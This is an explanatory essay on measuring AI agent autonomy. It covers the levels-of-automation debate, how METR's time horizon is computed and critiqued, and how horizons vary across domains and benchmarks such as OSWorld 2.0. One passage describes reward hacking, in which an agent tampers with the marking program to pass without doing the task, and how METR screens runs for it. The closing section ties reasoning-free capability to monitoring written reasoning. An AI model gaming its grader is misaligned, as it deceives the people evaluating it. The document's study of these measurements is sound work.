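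Mica Endsley's commentary, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), also defends levels, as one factor among several. Endsley, known for research on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017): the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less able they are to take over. If that is right, designers can't ignore how much they automate, since this affects whether anyone will be able to step in. But in a diagram in Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, designers choose a level for each function, rather than one for the whole machine, and decide when it applies. Endsley therefore accepts much of the case for tying levels to tasks.

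Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argued against keeping levels of automation. They noted that Kaber defended levels because they are useful and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They replied that a model that predicts badly isn't useful in a nuclear plant, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a faulty theory. They doubted that finer detail would rescue the idea after 65 years of research.

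A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation had regular effects on people's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of these experiments used participants who weren't students, and they added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Across these five experiments, routine performance improved with more automation in one, worsened in another and showed no clear trend in three. In the nuclear experiment, operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, whereas the usual theory predicts a decline.

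Five experiments are too few to show that levels never predict anything in complex work. Some trends may be missing only because the samples were small, since the method of ranking results depended on statistical significance. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about that method themselves, and they accept that levels may predict performance in simple work settings. Their table still undermines any confident claim that results from students in a laboratory carry over to experts in a control room.

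Their example from aviation is more persuasive because it comes from everyday use. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines wrote policies that sorted cockpit automation into a simple hierarchy of levels. With experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

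Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on drilling automation where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some engineers had tried levels and found no use for them.

Other contributors to the special issue took positions between these. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simplifying and elaborating the model of stages and levels could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens, who helped develop the four separate ratings, also combines stages and levels into an overall "degree of automation". Sheridan, quoted by EE World, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected it to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Kaber later suggested a compromise in which designers use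 levels for a first sketch of a system and methods such as Coactive Design for the details.

The argument from human factors shows that an autonomy level is incomplete without a task and a situation, but a level can still be informative when people already share that context. "Paris is 300 kilometres away" is informative among people standing in the same place, and a driving level is informative for a similar reason, since the task is always driving. A general-purpose agent, however, can do many tasks, so users who hear that it "acts without supervision" may think of anything from sorting emails to paying suppliers.

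Jamieson and Skraaning recognise that tying levels to tasks also has a danger. If researchers keep adding separate scales for each stage, function and situation, they may end up describing unique cases instead of making general predictions that designers can use. For instance, readers can infer little from the expenses table about how the same agent would handle a visa application. Only tests on many tasks can show how far a result for one task applies to another.

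## How does a time horizon turn many tasks into one figure?

METR tests agents on many tasks and summarises each agent's results as a length of human time, called its *time horizon*. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant in the real world. A manager learns very little from hearing that an agent scored 71% on a benchmark, but most managers have some idea of what an employee can do in four hours.

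A time horizon can only summarize many tasks in one figure if agents find longer tasks harder. METR's post "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at the shortest tasks. METR's explanation is that agents often have the skills for each step of a long task but struggle to string many steps together.

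### From attempts to a success curve

METR first collects tasks and times people on them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* collection, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task might be to write a working function and another to train a classifier, and a program scores the result. Usually about four professionals attempt each task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

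METR then chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. The resulting agent makes six independent attempts at each task in the main set, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. Some of these runs may involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing mark without doing the task, perhaps by tampering with the marking program. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

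METR now has a human time and several outcomes for each task. An agent might have succeeded in five of six attempts at a task that takes people 50 minutes, and in one of six at a task that takes them nine hours. To summarise these results, METR fits a logistic curve, which shows the probability of success falling in an S shape from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. METR chooses the position and steepness that make the observed outcomes as likely as possible.

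Some tasks are so similar that an agent that can do one can probably do the others. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task counts a third as much as a task that is alone in its family.

### A worked example

The fitted success curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

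where t is the human time of a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) are multiplied by e⁻ᵇ.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6, so each doubling in task length cuts its odds of success by about 45%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 7.66 halvings. If the curve held that far, the 99% horizon would be about 1.2 minutes.

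| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The curve is shallow, so this agent would still complete almost a quarter of 16-hour tasks but would fail one in twelve 15-minute tasks.

Real agents have had curves of about this shape. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These values imply a steepness of about 0.56.

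The same post shows that the order of two agents can depend on the chosen probability. xAI's Grok 4 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. But o3 ranked above Grok 4 at 80%, where its horizon of 20 minutes shared the record at the time. Some of this difference may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method with a version that gives every AI's curve the same steepness, and that version predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. Curves with the same steepness never cross, so they would rank all agents in the same order at every probability.

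METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and time people on them reliably. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate. If a fault made one short task in 50 impossible, no agent could average 99% on short tasks. The 1.2 minutes in the worked example is therefore only what the formula implies. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends.

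### What a four-hour horizon doesn't mean

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent can run alone. Handing over a shorter task can still be risky. The agent in the worked example fails at one in five tasks that take a person 48 minutes. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone will notice it. A script that crashes at once wastes a few minutes, but one that silently deletes the wrong customer records may cause trouble for months.

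A horizon also depends on both the agent and the collection of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian define p(t) as the agent's average chance of success over all tasks of length t in a specified collection. A different collection would give the same agent a different curve. METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they have clear instructions and automatic marking, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a particular company. METR has found quite different horizons in other domains.

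### Tasks of the same length

Even within METR's own collection, an average success rate of 50% can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it never does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance at each task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

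Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. For each AI and task, they checked whether the attempts were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If human time determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be unanimous. (This is much more than 3% because most tasks are far from any given AI's horizon, so it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at them.) The actual figure was 83%, so tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular AI.

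Retrying would therefore have helped GPT-5 little with the tasks it always failed, but the same consistency is useful when an agent has to repeat a job it can do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. For the four-hour agent in the worked example, it would be almost seven times shorter if attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success. Agents are thus more consistent across attempts than their success curves suggest.

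The differences between tasks also make the 80% horizon ambiguous. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss separated an agent's chance of success at a typical task of a given length from its average chance over all tasks of that length. The average curve is flatter because every length includes some unusually hard tasks and some unusually easy ones. Switching between the two curves changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. METR uses the average curve. The typical-task curve might be more useful to someone with a single ordinary task, but they would first need to know that the task was ordinary.

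### Is every doubling an equal gain?

METR charts progress in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Readers may take these as equal improvements, which would be right if doubling the time a task takes humans always made it harder for AIs by the same amount, as METR assumes when fitting its curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. In their main model, the logarithm of an AI's odds of success at a task is

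α − βθ,

where α reflects the AI's ability, θ is the difficulty of the task and β is a constant shared by all the AIs. The difficulty θ is the sum of three parts: a function f of the task's human time, an adjustment for its family and an adjustment for the individual task. METR's method treats f as a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f never fall as tasks get longer, and let the data determine its shape.

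The result was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A typical 20-minute task was barely harder for AIs than a typical 3-minute one. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian compared an AI with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found that the two had unusually similar chances of success at every task length.

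Lewis (2026) makes this argument more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To call one AI a big advance and another a small one, people need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Minutes, for example, are equal units of time but not necessarily of ability.

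Nguyen and Fithian's evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. They fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on others better than the straight-line version did on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's original margins of error. For most individual AIs, the data didn't clearly favor one method, and for the strongest AIs the methods gave nearly the same curves. The reanalysis therefore changes time horizon estimates more for older AIs than for recent ones.

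It could matter again as METR adds longer tasks. Nobody knows whether a task that takes people two weeks is as much harder than a one-week task as an eight-hour task is than a four-hour one. If f has another flat stretch there, horizons could shoot up while agents improve only slightly. If it becomes steeper, a real advance could look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see such stretches. (They also suggest reporting α itself, without converting it into minutes.)

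Nguyen and Fithian's analysis addresses only part of the time horizon's construct validity (whether it measures what people think it measures). They assume that METR's tasks are representative of real software work and that human time means the same thing for every task.

### Errors in the human times

The method treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), works out the effect of including this uncertainty.

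Random errors widened the margins of error by only 14%, but systematic errors mattered much more. If METR consistently timed unusually slow or fast people, and the error was as large as the usual spread between people, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. For a reported horizon of four hours, the true horizon might then be as short as 1 hour 44 minutes or as long as 9 hours 12 minutes.

METR averages only the successful attempts, which is one source of systematic error. If someone gives up after six hours, the task can take longer than that, but the average excludes their attempt. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's choice of people probably has the opposite effect, since it times newcomers to a project, and professionals who already knew the project would finish sooner.

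The *doubling time*, or how long it takes for the best agents' horizon to double, is much more robust than any one agent's horizon. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

This argument fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and agents would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

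### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

A success curve that falls with task length looks like the survival curves that doctors and engineers use, with the length of the task in place of a patient's or a machine's age. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the risk of failing in the next minute of human time if they haven't failed yet. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of success would be

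p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of four hours would succeed at a quarter of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed at only 6% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 23% on the logistic curve, but it would be more reliable on short tasks than on that curve, with an 80% horizon of 77 minutes instead of 48.

Ord found that this simple model explained METR's data well. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and in February 2026 Ord changed his mind, concluding that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If the risk is highest near the start, a person supervising an agent should check the early work carefully and can relax once the agent is well under way.

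Zhao shows that success curves can't support this conclusion. In an invented example, half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. An agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones, and its risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. The agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks, so the second hour reduces its success rate by a fifth. The fifth hour reduces it by only 7%. The risk seems to fall because nearly all successes at the longer lengths are on easy tasks, where the risk was low from the start.

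Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that it applies to any logistic success curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in the worked example. Such a curve could come from tasks in which the risk falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind can't show which, because METR tests each task at only one length.

Repeated attempts give more information about whether the risk of failure is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours of work without a failure. If the risk rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao therefore compared how often agents succeed twice at a task with how often they succeed once at a longer one.

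None of Zhao's main analyses showed the risk falling for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes), the results pointed to a rising risk and ruled out one that is constant or falls on average. In the newer data, Zhao first found the same result for nine of ten leading models, but it held for none of the ten when he used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

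This analysis depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, most importantly that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If long tasks are also harder from the start, failures could increase faster than human time even though the risk of failure doesn't rise during any task. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, for instance by stopping it at the points a human would reach after one, two and four hours. Until they do this on a large scale, a supervisor can't use a time horizon to decide when to check an agent's work.

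### Agents that outgrow the tasks

The best agents have improved so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test them. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new collection, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the larger collection "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents could do almost all of it.

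A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is as likely to succeed as to fail, so METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, the position of the curve depends on a handful of very long tasks, and the estimate becomes much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection of tasks.

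METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

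*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing an article in The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR earlier estimated doubling times of about seven months for 2019 to 2024 and 4.3 months for the period since 2023. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

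The method doesn't assume this exponential growth. METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, and the steady trend appears only when the estimates are plotted against time. In its 2025 paper, METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which fitted the horizons much worse than an exponential curve. Progress has also been faster than informed observers expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. That is about a work week, although METR's new tasks make the comparison loose.

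The work-week figure is less certain than the trend. If the human times behind it had a systematic error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Better measurements would take a lot of skilled work. Timing four professionals on one 40-hour task takes 160 hours, and 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. At the current rate of progress, the best agents' horizon would double about seven times in those two years.

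## How much do time horizons differ between kinds of task?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they may be a poor guide to other kinds of work. The differences could be very large. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI described a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that used chess instead of software. It gave the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although they could not have done an office job. The calculation relied on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time.

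METR published the first systematic comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, in July 2025. METR estimated horizons for science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and driving, and looked for kinds of task where a horizon makes no sense.

### Horizons from published scores

For this study, METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new tests, and it handled data on Tesla's driving software separately.

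A few benchmarks publish results for each task, or for easy, medium and hard groups. METR could fit a success curve to these results in nearly the usual way, after allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to find both the position and the steepness of a curve. METR therefore assumed a steepness of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

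Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40, and a model scores 60%. If we assume a steepness of 0.6, its horizon is about 33 minutes. If the true steepness is 1.2, the horizon is 28 minutes, so the error is small. But for a model that scores 95%, the horizon is 12 hours at a steepness of 0.6 and two and a half hours at 1.2. The shortcut is therefore fairly safe when a model gets about half the tasks right, but not when it gets nearly all of them right. METR found this kind of error in competitive programming, where the shortcut greatly exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut agreed with the original method to within a factor of two, and usually to within 25%.

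METR's estimates of how long these tasks take people were rougher than in its main work. For desktop tasks, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations and adjusted it upwards because people succeeded only 72% of the time. For competitive programming, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, used the times similar problems had taken him while he was preparing for job interviews, which were about 8, 20 or 40 minutes depending on difficulty. For one set of mathematics problems, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

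### The spread in 2025

On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's original tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, so its results were not peculiar to its own tasks.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading group, at around one or two minutes. In these tests an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, or sometimes by reading a web page's underlying structure. Horizons were growing at a similar rate to the leading group's, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been part of the problem. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, had reported them in more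 than 75% of a sample of failures. METR doubted that they could explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

Time horizons grew most slowly for driving. Tesla's took about 20 months to double, compared with about three months for a set of mock mathematics contests. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If the risk of a takeover is constant, the 50% horizon is the average time between takeovers multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A car whose driver takes over once an hour on average has a horizon of 42 minutes. But the data came from surveys and apps used by Tesla owners, who may turn the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could find no usable data from it, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla more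 than self-driving cars in general.

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had little evidence about domains with short horizons. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always easy to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on. The benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

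### Computer use since then

The 2025 horizons for computer use are out of date. According to Epoch AI, the tasks in OSWorld took people a median of 112 seconds, and the best agents of spring 2025 completed a little over 40% of them. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%.

The benchmark's successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned web portal. It must read the company's rules, collect receipts from email, match them with bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. During the work, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting it. In June 2026 the best agent,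 based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available credit when partly finished work also counted.

METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon from these scores by assuming that every task is of typical length. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older tasks, which take people about two minutes, and this implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. Its 20.6% on the newer tasks implies about 20 minutes. Both figures are around ten times the computer-use horizon of early 2025, but this crude estimate suggests that the gap with software tasks had narrowed little. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon on software tasks for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is 35 to 55 times longer.

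Agents have improved again since June. Steel's *osworld 2*, a page that tracks results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion, which would be a horizon of about an hour by the same shortcut. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the marking, so the comparison with June is rough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% in September, up from 65.7% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This score includes partial credit and covers a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it can't be compared with either figure for full completion.

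For newer models, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists results on a different test, Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. Agents can do much of this test by writing code or typing commands, and XLANG Lab notes that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the test's public tasks. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is good at using graphical software.

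### When length predicts little

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if task length had too little effect on success, meaning that the steepness was below 0.25 for more than half of the models tested on it. At a steepness of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

Time horizons are a poor measure of how well models answer questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Reporting this as a 17-hour time horizon would wrongly suggest that the model could do two days of work, because it had only answered short questions about long recordings.

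METR tested whether irrelevant footage in long videos was hiding a link between length and success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video someone needs to see to answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. Someone asked for the colour of a car in the final scene, for example, can skip to that scene.

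Price was no better as a measure of task size. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with their market prices, a job's price range was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. This surprised METR, because the jobs resembled software tasks on which the time humans needed did predict success.

These results count against using video length or price as a substitute for human time. They are weaker evidence against human time itself, because METR had no timings of people answering the video questions. The science questions provide more direct evidence. Experts' estimates of how long each question would take predicted the results of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, fairly well, but only weakly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly. A time horizon can therefore be meaningful in a domain for one generation of models but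 not for the next.

### Easy for people, hard for agents

OSWorld 2.0 allows a better test of human time because two people timed each task. It counts a task as easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. It counts a task as easy for agents if the average partial score of five models was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
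|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were harder for agents too, but the short ones were not easy. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. That share is one ninth, which suggests that the group was very small, perhaps only nine tasks, so the exact percentage means little. But the results for full completion also suggest that agents found short tasks hard. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. A success curve with METR's usual steepness and the same overall scores would predict roughly 30% to 40% for half-hour tasks. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

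Time horizons differ because some tasks demand things that are hard for agents but add little to the time a person needs. In a hotel booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agents work from separate screenshots, so the button has moved by the time they locate it and click. Editing a picture or a video is similarly hard for agents, whereas a person can see at once whether the result looks right.

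XLANG Lab labelled the tasks with ten such demands. Agents were weakest when they had to work out something they hadn't been told, keep track of many items, settle conflicting information or respond to changes mid-task. A purchase order can combine several of these. While the agent is reading one request, a colleague may send a message that overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction may change the budget. An agent that has settled on a plan may then finish the order under the old rule.

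*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that trends in time horizons on software tasks carry over only partly to general computer use. That seems right, though the benchmark doesn't show that task length is irrelevant. Its designers chose difficulties that earlier tests had neglected, so drifting pop-ups and mid-task corrections may be more common in the benchmark than in an ordinary working day.

### Ratings from experienced workers

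*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relation between task length and success, across a much wider range of work. If success falls steeply with length, each improvement in AI takes models from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which is the "crashing wave" of the title. If success falls only slightly, each improvement raises the success rate on short and long tasks together, which is the "rising tide". The July 2026 version of the paper, based on more than 60,000 ratings, favours the rising tide.

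The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, which were about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of up to about 150 words, each containing all the information needed. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words.

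People with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the scenario was realistic. They also estimated how long it would take a person, and rated answers from five models from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes. The final data cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

The raters accepted 60% of the answers. Success fell only very slowly as the time a task takes humans increased. The table compares the single curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all models with the curve for an agent that has a four-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.6, which is typical of METR's tasks.

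| Human time | Mertens and colleagues' curve | METR-style agent with a four-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 77% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 6% |

Applying the formula correctly to the flatter curve gives a horizon of about 100 hours at 50% reliability and less than three seconds at 80%, but neither figure would help an employer.

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in a similar analysis they ran on METR's data. Their 0.27 is equivalent to a slope of about 0.08 per doubling of human time, a third of the minimum that METR required in its cross-domain study. By METR's standard, their tasks have no meaningful time horizon.

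The flat curve also distorts measures of progress. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which appears faster than METR's trend. In the same data, success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to a little over 70%. At that pace, the failure rate takes between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure the change in success rates, because a tiny upward shift in a nearly flat curve greatly increases the length of task that models can do at a given success rate.

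### Why are the two curves so different?

METR's collection includes tasks that take people only seconds, which could have made its curve steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference in slope. Separate curves for each model were mostly no steeper than the combined one.

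The subject of the work doesn't fully explain this either. Slopes varied between occupation groups, from 0.39 in personal care to no detectable slope in about half the groups. But computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the average.

Mertens and colleagues suspect that the nature of the tasks matters most. An agent in METR's tests works with tools over many steps, and a program checks the result. The models in the workers' survey wrote one answer from a complete description, with no files, software or people to consult, and a person judged how it read.

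This difference could make long tasks look too easy. A tenth of the scenarios supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, but each answer was limited to 700 words. Few people would spend three days writing 700 words, so most of those hours presumably go into gathering information, checking it and dealing with other people, and the scenarios either included the results of that work or left it out. A rater may also accept a plausible plan whose faults would appear only when somebody tried to carry it out. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios exclude work with files, software and repeated conversations. They point out that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks and made the curve steeper. This is true if raters penalise incomplete answers, but not if a short answer gives them less to criticise.

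The survey is therefore good evidence that the time a task takes a person poorly predicts whether a model can write an acceptable answer when it has all the information. It doesn't show that an agent could do a 25-hour job almost as reliably as a one-hour job.

### The same model without written reasoning

Horizons also depend on whether a model is allowed to write out its reasoning before it answers, as current models usually do. Safety researchers want to know how much a model can do without this, because people can monitor written reasoning but can't easily follow what happens inside the model.

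In September 2026, researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without letting it reason in writing. In 31 of them, it had to answer in a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. They estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Faisal reports that with reasoning and tools, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week, which is 60 to 160 times longer. Some of that gap comes from differences between the tasks, since the tests without reasoning include many puzzles and little work that anyone would pay for.

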